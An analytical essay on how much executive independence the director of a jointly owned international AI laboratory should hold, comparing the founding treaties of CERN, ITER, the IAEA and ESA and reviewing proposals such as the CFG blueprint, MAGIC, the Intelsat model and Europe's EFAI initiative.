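# How much authority the head of a joint AI laboratory should hold against its member states

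## Directors, councils and the idea of a joint AI laboratory

A joint AI laboratory is a laboratory that several governments own and fund together to develop advanced artificial intelligence. Advanced AI here means general-purpose systems like those OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell today, or their successors. In most proposals, each member state sends representatives to a council, which votes on the budget and appoints a director to run the laboratory. The director's title varies, from Director-General to chief executive.

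The hard part of writing that director's mandate is deciding how much executive independence to grant, meaning how far the director can make decisions and keep to them when member governments object. A director with very little independence ends up doing what the loudest member wants, while one with a great deal is an unelected official in charge of something governments regard as strategic. Governments have struck this balance before, and four of their attempts are worth studying: CERN (particle physics), ITER (nuclear fusion), the IAEA (nuclear inspections) and ESA (space).

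### Why people say "CERN for AI"

The idea is usually called "CERN for AI". Hoos and Irgens, who sit on the board of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, write that thousands of AI scientists and technologists in Europe have been calling for one for nearly ten years. They compare Europe's position today with that after the Second World War, when its physicists were leaving for the United States and no single European country could match the American or Soviet programmes. Twelve countries pooled their money and founded CERN in 1954. Many of Europe's AI researchers now work for American companies, so Hoos and Irgens propose the same solution.

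Some advocates of a joint AI laboratory attribute CERN's success to six features they want to copy. CERN is founded on a treaty. No company, single nation or outside body such as the European Commission controls it directly. Each member sends both a scientific and a political delegate to the council. Funding is stable over decades, the work is concentrated in one place, and visiting scientists take what they learn back home. The list does not establish which of these features caused CERN's success. It addresses control by outsiders and by single members, but not how much control the members should collectively have over the director.

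Politicians have used CERN's name more loosely. In Paris in February 2025, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe wanted to replicate CERN's success, and tied this to a plan for very large data centres, or "gigafactories". When journalists asked whether Switzerland, CERN's host country, could join, a Commission spokeswoman said the reference was symbolic, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*. Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of playing with words, and on this point they seem to be right, because a string of data centres is not an organisation with members and a head.

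Even people who use the name carefully don't agree on what it means. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) sorts the proposals into five distinct concepts and finds no consistent view of form, function or purpose. Some advocates want an institute that studies AI safety and builds no systems of its own, according to Chatham House, the British think tank. Others want to compete at the frontier. The difference matters a great deal for the director, because the head of a safety institute mostly hands out computing time and publishes papers, while the head of a frontier laboratory holds the weights of its models. Weights are the files of numbers that make up a trained system, and anyone who copies them has the system.

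### Whether one exists

No joint AI laboratory appears to be operating as of early December 2026. On 2 December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, together with the Commission, launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which is to build a non-profit research laboratory. The French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), puts the initial resources at more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD and the German firm Schwarz Digits, have committed €800 million of that over five years. The seven states plan to add 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips developers use to train AI.

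Spread over a year, that last figure equals only about 11,400 chips running day and night. Private companies were already building clusters of more than 100,000 chips in early 2025, according to *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that advocates a joint AI laboratory.

Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* describes a planned structure with two layers. The states are preparing a European digital infrastructure consortium to pool public computing capacity. That consortium will be the shareholder of the laboratory, a non-profit European company that will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. An advisory committee of scientists and entrepreneurs will help choose the leadership. Neither the consortium nor the company exists yet, nobody has named a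 director, and the organisers expect to start operations in the second quarter of 2027.

If this goes ahead, EFAI would meet the definition on ownership but only partly on funding, since companies supply most of the declared money and the states mainly supply machine time. There is also reason for caution about the date. EFAI appears to continue a Franco-German and Commission plan for a non-profit laboratory, which CFG, in *Frontier AI initiative*, expected to start in the first quarter of 2026. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* that the laboratory's funding, location and leadership were still undecided that February.

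RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, is the EU scheme that people most often mistake for a joint laboratory. The Commission launched its pilot in November 2025 as a "virtual institute" that coordinates computing power, data, talent and research money across the EU. The pilot has €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and a further €600 million is to buy researchers time at the gigafactories, according to InfoCom's *Νέα ευρωπαϊκή πρωτοβουλία για την επιτάχυνση των επιστημονικών ανακαλύψεων μέσω ΤΝ* (2025). Member states take part through a coordination platform. The Commission still has to settle RAISE's long-term governance with them as part of the next EU budget, Il Denaro's *IA* noted at the launch.

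A year on, RAISE has grown mainly through donations. At a summit in Dublin in October 2026, the Commission presented pledges from Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral, Elsevier and others, along with three online platforms for researchers (The Brussels Times, *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*). The Commission itself selects which RAISE-funded researchers get Google's tools, according to trend's *Google KI für europäische Forscher verfügbar*. RAISE is therefore a Commission programme for sharing resources that others own, not a joint AI laboratory, and its history offers no precedent for a director's mandate.

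Several other projects come close in one respect or another:

- Two public research institutes, Germany's DFKI and France's Inria, have planned a joint AI centre with offices in both countries, DW reports. The partners are institutes, and there are only two of them.
- SPRIND, a German federal innovation agency, is funding ten separate teams from five countries.
- The Commission is running a competition to fund a single project that will train a frontier model, which it announced in the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026).
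- CERN itself has agreed with the French company Mistral to build a model for collider physics, with no public budget or timetable, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*.

### Four organisations and their directors

CERN runs particle accelerators near Geneva, the largest being the Large Hadron Collider. It has 25 member states, all European except Israel. Its council hires a director to keep the accelerators running, plan the next ones, and give physicists from hundreds of universities the collisions they need for their experiments.

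ITER is building a single experimental fusion reactor in southern France. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They contribute mostly in kind, delivering magnets, vessel sections and other components instead of cash. The director has to turn those parts into a working reactor and has spent much of the time explaining delays.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. About 180 states belong to it, but only 35 sit on its council, the Board of Governors. The agency's director must ensure that inspections are carried out and then report honestly what the inspectors found.

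ESA, the European Space Agency, has 23 member states and develops satellites, probes and rockets. Every member pays towards the science programme, but most other programmes are optional, and each government decides which to join. Part of the director's job is therefore to persuade governments to join, since a programme that too few of them want to fund will not go ahead.

None of these closely resembles an AI laboratory, though the reasons differ. CERN publishes its results, and no government would gain a military or commercial edge by learning of the Higgs boson first, so its members can leave the physics to physicists. They might be less willing to defer to a director who decides which of them gets early access to a powerful model. CERN also works slowly. According to Chatham House, more than 10,000 scientists and engineers took about a decade to design and build its Large Hadron Collider.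 The director of an AI laboratory may have to decide within days whether to stop a training run, even if the council does not meet for another three months.

ITER is an imperfect comparison for a joint AI laboratory because its members agreed on what to build before they hired anyone. An AI laboratory has no agreed design to complete, so its director would choose goals as well as meet them. The comparison is more useful when members contribute in kind, as EFAI's states intend to do with computing time. Whatever the research is about, the director then depends on resources that others control, as ITER's does.

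The IAEA is the best guide to reporting bad news about member states, because that is part of its director's job. But the IAEA inspects reactors that others built, whereas the head of an AI laboratory would be reporting on the laboratory's own models, with a budget and a reputation at stake. ESA's optional programmes work because a country that skips a lunar mission loses little, but a general-purpose AI model would still affect a country that declined to pay for it.

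### Why governments delegate, and how directors drift

*Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (Hawkins, Lake, Nielson and Tierney, 2006) gives the standard account of delegation, which it treats as a conditional grant of authority. A principal, here the member states acting through the council, lets an agent act on its behalf and can take the authority back.

Governments give a director authority partly because the laboratory's staff know more than they do. No foreign ministry can judge whether a training method is sound. The other main reason is that governments distrust each other. France may not want a German ministry running the laboratory, and Germany may not want a French one, but both can accept a director who belongs to neither.

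The director's expertise is useful, but it also makes the director hard to check. Suppose the director tells the council that a new model needs four more months of testing. That may be true, or the director may want the computing time for a favourite project, and the council cannot tell which without experts of its own. Hawkins and his co-authors call independent action that the principal does not want "agency slack", and divide it into shirking (doing less work than promised) and slippage (steering the work towards the agent's own preferences). Slippage is probably the bigger worry when ambitious scientists are in charge.

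Councils can try to control a director through detailed rules, reporting duties, careful selection, rival bodies that check the director's work, and punishment. All of these have drawbacks. For example, a council that hires enough experts to verify everything pays for the same expertise twice, once in the laboratory and once on its own staff.

Another difficulty is that the council has to agree before it can correct the director. An example shows how much room this leaves the director. A council of seven, the number of EFAI's founding states, could disagree over how long to test a model before release. The governments' ideal periods are one month, two months, and so on up to seven, and each government prefers a period closer to its own ideal. The director picks a period, and the council needs two-thirds of all members, or five votes, to overrule the director.

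The director can then set any period from three to five months without being overruled. At three months only four governments want longer, and at five months only four want shorter, but overruling the director takes five. At two and a half months, five governments want a longer period and can impose it. If a simple majority of four could overrule the director, only a period of exactly four months would stand. If overruling took all seven, any period from one month to seven would stand.

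This analysis depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the council knows what testing took place; if only the director knows, the real range is wider. The second is that the director acts first and the council must then find the votes to object. In that order, the two-thirds rule protects the director. If the director instead needed five votes for permission, the same rule would let any three governments block the plan.

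### Independence on paper and in practice

A director's actual independence, or what they can do in practice, often differs from the formal independence that the founding text grants. A director with sweeping powers who needs the largest contributor's vote for a second term next spring will probably think twice before using them. A similar gap could arise under EFAI's plan, because the laboratory is to choose its own projects but the states are to supply public computing time. A state that disliked a project might withhold that time by claiming its machines were busy.

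Chatham House argues that CERN's treaty status, legal immunities and direct government funding give it more insulation from political pressure than even national laboratories have. That is a fair description of its formal position. But governments can also use their direct funding to put pressure on CERN, and how often they do so depends on practice rather than formal rules.

A director can also have more power than the statute grants. Robert Cox, who had worked for many years at the International Labour Organization, argued in "The Executive Head" (1969) that the quality of executive leadership might matter more than any other factor in whether an international organisation gains authority. In his account, a head's power depends on relations with the organisation's staff and with member states, including the politics inside those states. A director who knows which minister, union or industry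 in a country wants the project to succeed can press a reluctant government through them. Cox drew heavily on the ILO, and it is hard to tell how much of a leader's success came from skill and how much from favourable circumstances. Still, if he is right, one cannot tell who is in charge of an organisation from its statute alone.

Haftel and Thompson (2006), in "The Independence of International Organizations", tried to measure the independence of regional economic organisations. They scored each organisation on whether decisions can pass without every government's consent, whether it has a secretariat with powers of its own, and whether a third party settles disputes. The measure's great merit is that two people reading the same treaties should arrive at much the same score.

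The measure leaves out most of what matters for a laboratory. It rates the organisation as a whole, so a strong court can raise the score of a body whose head is weak. It does not capture who knows what, who controls the money from month to month, or whether the director hopes for another term. It could not distinguish a newly appointed director from one six months away from a renewal vote if both worked under identical texts. It is a sensible first check on a draft, but it predicts the director's behaviour poorly.

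### The five decisions

Anyone drafting the director's mandate has to settle five things.

1. **Management.** Who hires staff, signs contracts and moves money between teams, and above what sum does the council have to agree?
2. **Research direction.** Who decides what the laboratory studies and trains? Some of these choices may be reserved matters, decisions that the founding text keeps for the council.
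3. **Reporting.** What may the director tell the members, or the public, when one of the members would rather keep it quiet?
4. **Appointment.** Who proposes candidates, what majority elects one, how long is the term, and can the director seek another?
5. **Dismissal.** On what grounds can the council end the appointment early, and by what majority? If a few annoyed governments can do it at their next meeting, generous answers to the first three questions will not be worth much.

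## What the founding texts of CERN, ITER, the IAEA and ESA give their heads

The governments behind CERN, ITER, the IAEA and ESA settled most of these five questions in their founding treaties. The oldest is CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), cited here as amended in 1971. The IAEA's Statute followed in 1956. Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office published ESA's 1975 Convention in *Convention on the Establishment of a European Space Agency* (1981). ITER's Agreement is the newest, and its text accompanies the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006).

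In the table, a majority "of all" means a majority of the whole membership, so an absence or abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Neither affects a majority "of those voting". ITER's council tries for consensus on many questions. If that fails, it uses weighted voting, in which a member's vote reflects its contribution.

| | CERN | ITER | IAEA | ESA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Title** | Director-General, chief executive officer | Director-General, chief executive officer | Director General, chief administrative officer | Director General, chief executive officer |
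| **Relation to the council** | Council sets policy and can delegate further authority | "Responsible to the Council" | Under the Board's authority and "control" | Acts under the council's "directives" |
| **Who appoints senior staff** | Council, on the director's recommendation (two-thirds of all) | Council, on the director's proposal (consensus or weighted vote) | Director, under Board regulations | Council, on the director's recommendation (two-thirds of all) |
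| **Who appoints other staff** | Council on paper, mostly the director in practice | Director | Director, under Board regulations | Director, on the council's authority |
| **Who proposes programme and budget** | Director submits the budget; no rule on who proposes programmes | Director prepares both | Director drafts the budget, Board submits it; no rule on a general programme | Director may propose programmes; an annex governs finance |
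| **Who adopts the programme** | Council (two-thirds of all for a new programme) | Council (unanimity for the first plan, then consensus or weighted vote for yearly updates) | Board approves individual projects (majority of those voting) | Council (majority of all) |
| **Who adopts the budget** | Council (two-thirds of those voting) | Council (unanimity for the total, consensus or weighted vote for each year) | Board, then General Conference (two-thirds of those voting in each) | Council (two-thirds of all; for a programme budget, two-thirds of participating states) |
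| **Term** | Council decides | Five years, plus one extension of up to five | Four years | Council decides |
| **Majority to appoint** | Two-thirds of all | Unanimity | Majority of those voting on the Board, unless it requires two-thirds; General Conference must approve | Two-thirds of all |
| **Majority to renew** | No separate rule | Unanimity | No rule | No separate rule |
| **Majority to dismiss** | Two-thirds of all | Unanimity, for "replacement" | No rule | Two-thirds of all |
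| **Right to attend council meetings** | Yes, without a vote | Yes, unless the council decides otherwise | No rule | Yes, without a vote |

"No rule" means only that the treaty does not settle the point. A council can settle it in its own rules of procedure, and can later change those rules without amending the treaty.

### Acting without permission

The IAEA's director is a "chief administrative officer", while the heads of CERN, ITER and ESA are chief executive officers. The title alone probably matters little, because under the UN Charter the Secretary-General is also a chief administrative officer, and several Secretaries-General have done much more than administrative work.

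The rest of the IAEA Statute weakens the director. It gives the Board the authority to carry out the agency's functions and places the director "under the authority of and subject to the control of" the Board. The director has to follow the regulations the Board adopts, and acts on its instructions even when signing agreements on the agency's legal immunities.

ESA's director has a much stronger position. The ESA Convention empowers the director to take "all measures necessary" to manage the agency, execute its programmes, implement its policy and fulfil its purpose, "in accordance with the directives issued by the Council". The council can narrow that power at any time, but only by adopting a directive. If a contractor went bankrupt in August and the council next met in October, ESA's director could presumably start looking for a replacement at once, within the financial rules. The IAEA's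 director would first have to find a Board regulation that allowed it.

ITER's director has almost the same general power as ESA's, and must use it consistently with the Agreement and the council's decisions. Being "responsible to the Council" means answering to it for how the job goes, not needing its permission before acting.

CERN's Convention has no such general grant, which is odd given that so many people propose to copy CERN. It makes the director chief executive officer and legal representative, and an annexed protocol covers the director's handling of money. The council may delegate authority to act for the organisation "in other matters" by a vote of two-thirds of all members (17 of today's 25). Read strictly, the Convention gives a new director no authority beyond legal representation and finance until the council delegates it.

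That reading may be too strict. A chief executive officer can surely run the organization, and the delegation clause may only concern dealings with outsiders. But copying CERN's wording would leave the question to lawyers. The Convention also has no rule for withdrawing a delegation. A simple majority of those voting decides any matter without a special rule, so the council could arguably withdraw a delegation by a narrow vote, even though granting one requires the votes of 17 states.

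CERN's web page *Our Governance* describes a council that "controls" the organisation's scientific, technical and administrative activities, but under the Convention the council determines policy in those areas. The equally authoritative French text, printed in the Dutch treaty series as Tractatenblad's *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernfysisch onderzoek* (1969), has "ligne de conduite", a line of conduct. Setting a line of conduct leaves the director more room than control does, although the council could set a very detailed line.

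### ITER's safety clause

ITER's director has one duty that the heads of CERN, the IAEA and ESA lack. Under the ITER Agreement, the director must personally "be responsible for safety" and take the organisational measures needed to comply with French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing and several related subjects. The organisation's legal immunities do not weaken that duty.

The ITER Agreement gives the director grounds to refuse the council. If the members wanted to start the reactor before France had licensed it, the director could reply that the Agreement forbids it, and no majority of the council could remove that obligation.

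The ITER agreement also gives the host more influence than the other members. A council decision on these safety questions requires the consent of Euratom, the European nuclear body that holds the EU's seat at ITER. The clause that protects the director from government instructions applies only "without prejudice to" the safety article, so the director cannot use it to ignore a French regulator.

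A joint AI laboratory could do the same by making its director responsible for complying with the host state's AI law. The director could then refuse to skip a test that the law required. The other members might not accept this arrangement, because the host could change the law.

### Choosing staff

The order reverses on hiring. The IAEA's director is responsible for the "appointment, organization, and functioning of the staff", and the Statute reserves no senior appointments for the Board. However, the Board writes the regulations on hiring, pay and dismissal. The director must also put competence first when choosing staff, while considering geography and what each member contributes.

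ESA's council appoints and dismisses senior managers on the director's recommendation, and the director appoints all other staff. The council also defines which posts count as senior, so it could gain control over more appointments by adding posts to that category.

At ITER, the council appoints senior staff, and every staff appointment lasts at most five years. Some staff are seconded from the members. They work under the director's management authority but presumably expect to return to their old employers.

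CERN's clause is the strictest of the four as written, because the council appoints and dismisses "all staff" on the director's recommendation. A copy on one of CERN's own websites is missing words from the next sentence, which no longer makes sense. The remaining words mention appointments, subordinate bodies and directors, and appear to come from a power to delegate. The same copy says that member states "request" the director's international character, where the word should be "respect". A printed treaty series, such as the Dutch one, is a better source than that page for anyone who wants to borrow the clause.

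CERN (2023), the council's current rules of procedure, cites this clause in requiring a two-thirds majority of all members to appoint or dismiss "Council-appointed staff", which implies that someone else appoints the rest. CERN (2017), a set of slides on governance, lists the council's appointees as directors and department heads, chosen on the Director-General's proposal. Under the staff rules quoted in CERN's *Proposed Amendments to the Staff Rules and Regulations* (2011), the Director-General decides whether to renew fixed-term contracts. The Director-General therefore appears to do most of the hiring, but by delegation and not by treaty right.

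The 2011 rules also made it slow to remove the council's appointees. Before anyone could dismiss one for unsatisfactory service, the director had to consult a board of three people chosen by the council's president. The board heard both sides and gave an opinion. A director with a failing department head would have had to wait for that opinion while the work suffered. In the same paper, the management proposed letting the council keep senior managers past the age limit of 65, but only at the director's request and only until that director's term ended. The last condition is sensible because it stops an outgoing director from choosing the next one's team.

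### Controlling what reaches the vote

The council has the final vote on most large questions in all four organisations. A director can still have considerable influence by deciding what the council votes on.

ITER's director has the strongest position here. The Agreement lists 26 council powers, and for eight of them the council acts "on the proposal of the Director-General". These eight include the total budget, the management structure, senior appointments, the staff regulations and the rules on intellectual property. Read literally, the Agreement bars the council from appointing a senior manager whom the director has not proposed. The director can therefore block a candidate by not proposing them, but cannot make the council accept anyone. If the council keeps rejecting the director's candidates, the two have to agree on someone acceptable to both.

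CERN's director submits detailed budget estimates by 1 September each year, and a finance committee of all the member states examines them before the council does. The director needs the committee's permission to move money between the budget's main headings. The council cannot approve extra spending until it has approved the director's estimate of the cost, but it can require the director to produce that estimate, so the director cannot block the spending by withholding it.

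At the IAEA, the director only prepares the first draft of the budget. The Board then submits its own version to the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all member states, which can return it with recommendations. ESA's director "may" propose activities and programmes, but the Convention doesn't stop the council from acting without a proposal. According to ESA, its Industrial Policy Committee approves the contract proposals that come before it, so a director with the power to take "all measures necessary" may still need a committee of member states to approve a large purchase.

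Access to the council matters too, and CERN's director has the most. The Convention entitles the director to attend every meeting. Under the CERN rules of 2023, the director is also the council's secretary, attends even its closed sessions, and belongs to the small group that helps the president prepare the agenda. A member state that wants the organisation to draw up a council paper must write to both the president and the director at least a month ahead. This access lets a director notice problems early, but it could also make delegates reluctant to criticise a director who is present.

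ITER's council can ask its director to leave a meeting, but the director can request an extraordinary session. At CERN, only the president or at least five member states can do that. The head of an AI laboratory might need both the right to request a session and the right to stay in it during an emergency.

### Instructions from one government, and from all of them

All four treaties contain nearly the same clause on instructions. At CERN, ITER and ESA, the director and staff must not seek or receive instructions "from any government or from any authority external to" the organisation. Each member state promises not to try to influence them. At ITER, the clause also covers seconded staff, who might otherwise feel that they still worked for the ministry or institute that sent them.

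The IAEA's version is broader because it bars instructions from "any source external to the Agency", which would include a company, a charity or a rich donor. It is doubtful whether the word "authority" in the other treaties covers a private company. This hardly matters for particle physics, but private partners are to supply most of EFAI's declared money, and a chipmaker that has given the laboratory its machines may have views on what to train, so a drafter should use the IAEA's wording.

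The directors of CERN and ESA may accept gifts, subject to their councils' directions, if the donor's conditions are consistent with the organisation's purpose. This test is loose for an AI laboratory, because a donor who asked for a month's early access to each model would arguably pass it.

These clauses do not protect the director from the council, because they cover only instructions from outside the organisation, and the council is part of it. Suppose a minister telephones the director and asks for a model's release to be delayed until after an election. The director must refuse. But if the minister persuades enough other governments to adopt the request as a directive, the director must obey it. The clauses are still useful, because the minister has to find allies and argue the case in front of the other members. They do not stop the council from delaying the release.

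The number of allies needed can be small. Ordinary decisions at CERN and ESA take a simple majority of the member states voting, and a meeting is valid if just over half the members attend, which means 13 of 25 at CERN and 12 of 23 at ESA. Seven governments could outvote the rest of a meeting with minimum attendance, and fewer would be enough if some of those present abstained. At the IAEA, 24 of the 35 Board members must be present, so 13 could outvote the rest.

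Such poorly attended meetings are probably rare. CERN's rules also make surprise votes difficult, because substantive proposals must be in writing and delegates normally receive the papers two weeks ahead. Even so, CERN's council could give its director an order with far fewer than the 17 votes it needs to dismiss one. A director who is hard to dismiss may therefore still have little independence in day-to-day matters.

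The treaties give the director no obvious way to contest an instruction. At CERN, disputes between member states over the Convention can go to the International Court of Justice. ESA's members can go to arbitration against each other or against the agency. ITER's disputes go to consultation and mediation, with arbitration only if the parties agree. The IAEA's Board can ask the International Court for an opinion if the UN General Assembly allows it. A director who thinks a council decision breaches the treaty has no right to bring a case against the council under any of these procedures. An ITER or ESA director might try to bring a case in the organisation's name against a government that had pressured the staff, but the council could probably order the director to drop it.

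The director's only real protection against the council comes from duties that the treaty itself imposes. ITER's safety clause imposes one such duty. Under the IAEA Statute, when inspectors report that a state has broken its undertakings, the director "shall thereupon transmit the report" to the Board. The Board cannot use its "control" over the director to cancel that duty, even if a majority dislikes the report. If the members of an AI laboratory want the director to be able to halt a training run or report a dangerous result against the council's wishes, they should make these duties in the founding text.

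### Ranking the four

On paper, ITER's director has the most authority, followed by ESA's, CERN's and the IAEA's. ITER's director has a general power to manage, the widest control over proposals and a safety duty that the council cannot remove. Every member must agree to dismiss the director before the term ends, so a single loyal government can prevent it. ESA's director has the same general power and appoints most of the staff, but works under directives and has fewer exclusive rights of proposal. CERN's director depends on the council to delegate many of the powers that ESA's director holds by treaty. The IAEA's director ranks last because the Board controls how the director acts.

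First place in the ranking is more certain than the order of the middle two. CERN's council has evidently delegated many powers, and a CERN director who holds them, runs the council's secretariat and attends every meeting may well have more influence than the head of ESA. But the ranking measures what a director can count on if relations with the council go bad.

It also depends on which power matters most:

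- **Hiring.** The IAEA's director moves from last to first, and CERN's drops to last.
- **A second term.** ITER's director falls to the bottom, because any one member can refuse the extension.
- **Access to the council.** CERN's director leads.
- **Reporting on member states.** The IAEA's director is the only one with a treaty duty to pass on findings against them.
- **Security during the term.** ITER's director leads unless the IAEA's lack of a dismissal rule means that its Board has no power to dismiss at all, which is debatable.

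The CERN and ESA councils may also leave the post of director vacant for as long as they consider necessary and appoint an acting head with whatever powers they choose. A council that thought the treaty gave the director too much power could wait for the director's term to end and then leave the post vacant.

For an AI laboratory, the general power to manage probably matters most, because some decisions cannot wait for the council. That favours the ESA or ITER wording over CERN's. But ITER's director must ensure the quality of components that the members supply through their own national agencies, and the Agreement gives the director no authority over those agencies. Despite having the strongest mandate of the four, ITER's director later needed reforms to get the reactor's construction under control.

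## What published proposals for joint AI laboratories give the director

The governments that founded CERN, ITER, the IAEA and ESA at least outlined the director's powers in their treaties. People who propose joint AI laboratories mostly haven't done so yet. They write at length about computing power, membership and security, but much less about who would run the laboratory from day to day.

The proposals take three broad positions. Some would give the director strong powers under a council's loose supervision, others would give member states close control of the laboratory, and one would let a lead state make most decisions. Several concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do nearly all the economically useful work that people do.

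### A strong director under a distant council

CFG's blueprint gives the fullest description of the top job, which it calls Executive Director. Each member country would nominate a political representative to a Member Representative Board, where votes would depend partly on how much each country had invested. The board would appoint the Executive Director and, "if necessary", replace them. Four other directors, for research, infrastructure, security and operations, would join the Executive Director in a leadership team "collectively responsible for all internal decisions". But the team would share little real authority, because the Executive Director would "hold overriding power" and could appoint and dismiss the other four.

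Among the heads of CERN, ITER, the IAEA and ESA, only the head of the IAEA can choose senior staff without a council vote. The Executive Director would also have a very large budget. *CERN for AI*, an earlier outline of the same laboratory by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, puts its cost at €30–35 billion over three years, roughly thirty times what EFAI has announced.

Below the leadership team, CFG borrows from ARPA, the American military research agency now called DARPA. Programme directors would award grants and choose partners for projects lasting five to seven years, after a three-month trial in which they defend their plans before experts. The Executive Director would need the board's permission to put a layer of managers over them. CFG would also reserve at least a quarter of the laboratory's computing power and staff spending for basic research on making AI reliable, because it expects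 that money would otherwise shift to work with quicker results.

Under CFG's proposal, the member board would set strategy, decide which countries can join, approve large decisions about scaling up or releasing models, and read a quarterly report from the leadership. The leadership would handle everything else, with "full autonomy over day-to-day decisions".

Part of the case for this distance is that governments able to influence the funding of individual programmes might favour those that help their own companies. Hoos and Irgens, in Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, write that CERN's founders set it up for success by giving it autonomy. But that autonomy belonged mainly to the organisation, not to its director.

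A better argument for leaving contracts to the director is that the council can then properly do its more important job of examining strategy. CFG observes that many public institutions audit small spending in great detail while hardly anyone examines the big strategic choices. A council that spends its morning on one supplier's contract has less time to consider whether the laboratory should train its next model at all.

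CFG proposes two boards of independent experts to make up for the council's distance. The Mission Alignment Board would audit strategic decisions and publish parts of its findings. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on expanding programmes and releasing models, and would check that the laboratory follows its own safety framework. Both would report to the member board rather than to the Executive Director.

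The plan's weak point is the line between day-to-day and strategic decisions. The leadership would assign each research programme to a lower or an upper security tier, and only full members could use upper-tier models. Through this seemingly internal choice, the leadership would in effect decide which governments get access. Partial members would be unlikely to consider the choice administrative if it kept them from using a new medical model.

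The Executive Director would also have some control over oversight, because they could dismiss the Director of Security, who would share responsibility for enforcing the safety framework. CFG also proposes a Responsible Governance Plan, which would set out new checks to introduce once AI passes certain levels of capability. One passage says the member board and the Executive Director must both approve this plan, which would let the Executive Director veto new limits on their own power. Another passage gives final approval to the member board.

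The blueprint specifies no term of office for the Executive Director and no grounds for dismissal. It is also unclear whether replacing the director would be one of the "major decisions" that need a weighted supermajority.

CFG cites ESA as a model for its "clear division" between the council, which sets strategy, and the director, who runs operations. But ESA's director works under the council's directives, so a laboratory that copied ESA wouldn't get the full autonomy that CFG's blueprint promises.

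CFG also treats EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, as a warning about unclear hiring powers. However, according to the auditors' report that CFG cites, EuroHPC had reached only 36 staff, which it blamed on its small administrative team and the scarcity of specialists. Clear hiring powers are still worth having, but EuroHPC's case is weak evidence for them.

To save time, CFG would set up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, the EU legal form that EuroHPC uses, instead of negotiating a treaty. EuroHPC was operating ten months after its proposal. But the founding text would be EU law, so the EU could presumably rewrite the director's powers without the consent of Britain, Switzerland or Canada, all of which CFG wants as founding members.

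### Close control by the members

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a much more restrictive arrangement, in which MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would outlaw training runs above 10²⁴ calculations everywhere else. By the figure Juijn and colleagues use, OpenAI's GPT-4 had already taken about ten times that much computing, so the threshold is now mainly of historical interest.

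The reasoning behind MAGIC has held up better. Hausenloy and colleagues thought that auditing a finished system would be too late, because a system might become dangerous during training. Overseers would have to monitor training constantly and be able to abort it. *Taking control* (2023) proposes a similar plan for MAGIC and presents it as a way to give the world "democratic oversight" of AI development.

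MAGIC's members would have good reason to control it closely. Unlike members of CFG's laboratory, they could not let their own companies build rival models, so a country that was denied a model by the director would have nowhere else to get one. Governments that give up that much will probably want a say in more than the annual budget.

Hausenloy and colleagues propose that scientists at MAGIC, their joint laboratory, work in a closed facility with no internet connection. Scientists who leaked information could go to prison. The laboratory would also vet its research before sharing it with other researchers, including those from member countries. Whoever controlled the vetting could keep the members from learning of an important result.

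Member states would find it hard to control the director closely. A council that meets every three months can't provide constant oversight. The members could station representatives inside the laboratory with the power to stop a training run, but the director would effectively share the job with them. Or they could write the stopping rules in advance and leave the director to apply them. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest one such rule, under which MAGIC stops building and waits if it can't prove that its systems are safe. Someone would still have to judge the proof, and a director under pressure to deliver might accept weaker proof than the council would.

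Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralising safety research could slow it down. They suggest a looser alternative, a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. The members would then have to supervise several directors and guard more buildings, but they could also compare what the directors told them. This would help because the members' council knows less than the people it has hired.

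*A European Strategy for AI in science* (2025) makes a much milder proposal. In it, CERN, EMBL (molecular biology), ESO (astronomy) and ILL (materials) respond jointly to a European Commission consultation. They propose an AI Research Council that would set strategy and oversee how others carry it out, with a small number of Centres of Excellence organising the research. They mention no director, and don't explain who would sit on the council or how it would vote. The member states could have fairly close control if governments filled the seats, but perhaps very little if scientists did.

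Even if a proposal leaves out the director, someone would still have to do the job. CERN, EMBL, ESO and ILL suggest that large research organisations, which would include them, could host some of the centres. The head of a centre at CERN would presumably answer to CERN's director, who answers to CERN's council, while the AI Research Council set the centre's strategy. If the two councils disagreed, the head of the centre would have to choose between them or, more likely, wait for them to agree.

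### One lead state in charge

The model for this position is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Intelsat began with a 1962 American law that created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a satellite system with other countries. Telephone companies and other carriers held half of the company's shares, and the public held the rest. The US president appointed three of COMSAT's fifteen directors.

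In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat under interim agreements. The agreements divided the work between a committee of members, which governed the organisation, and COMSAT, which managed the satellite system and hired other companies to develop the technology. COMSAT therefore did the director's job, although it was a company and was tied to one member, the United States.

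Votes on the committee depended on each member's telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1% at the start and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. On fourteen important matters, it also needed the support of members holding another 12.5%, which had to include at least some European members. But if a dispute over the budget, contracts or launches lasted more than 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, exactly the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia, so European governments could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

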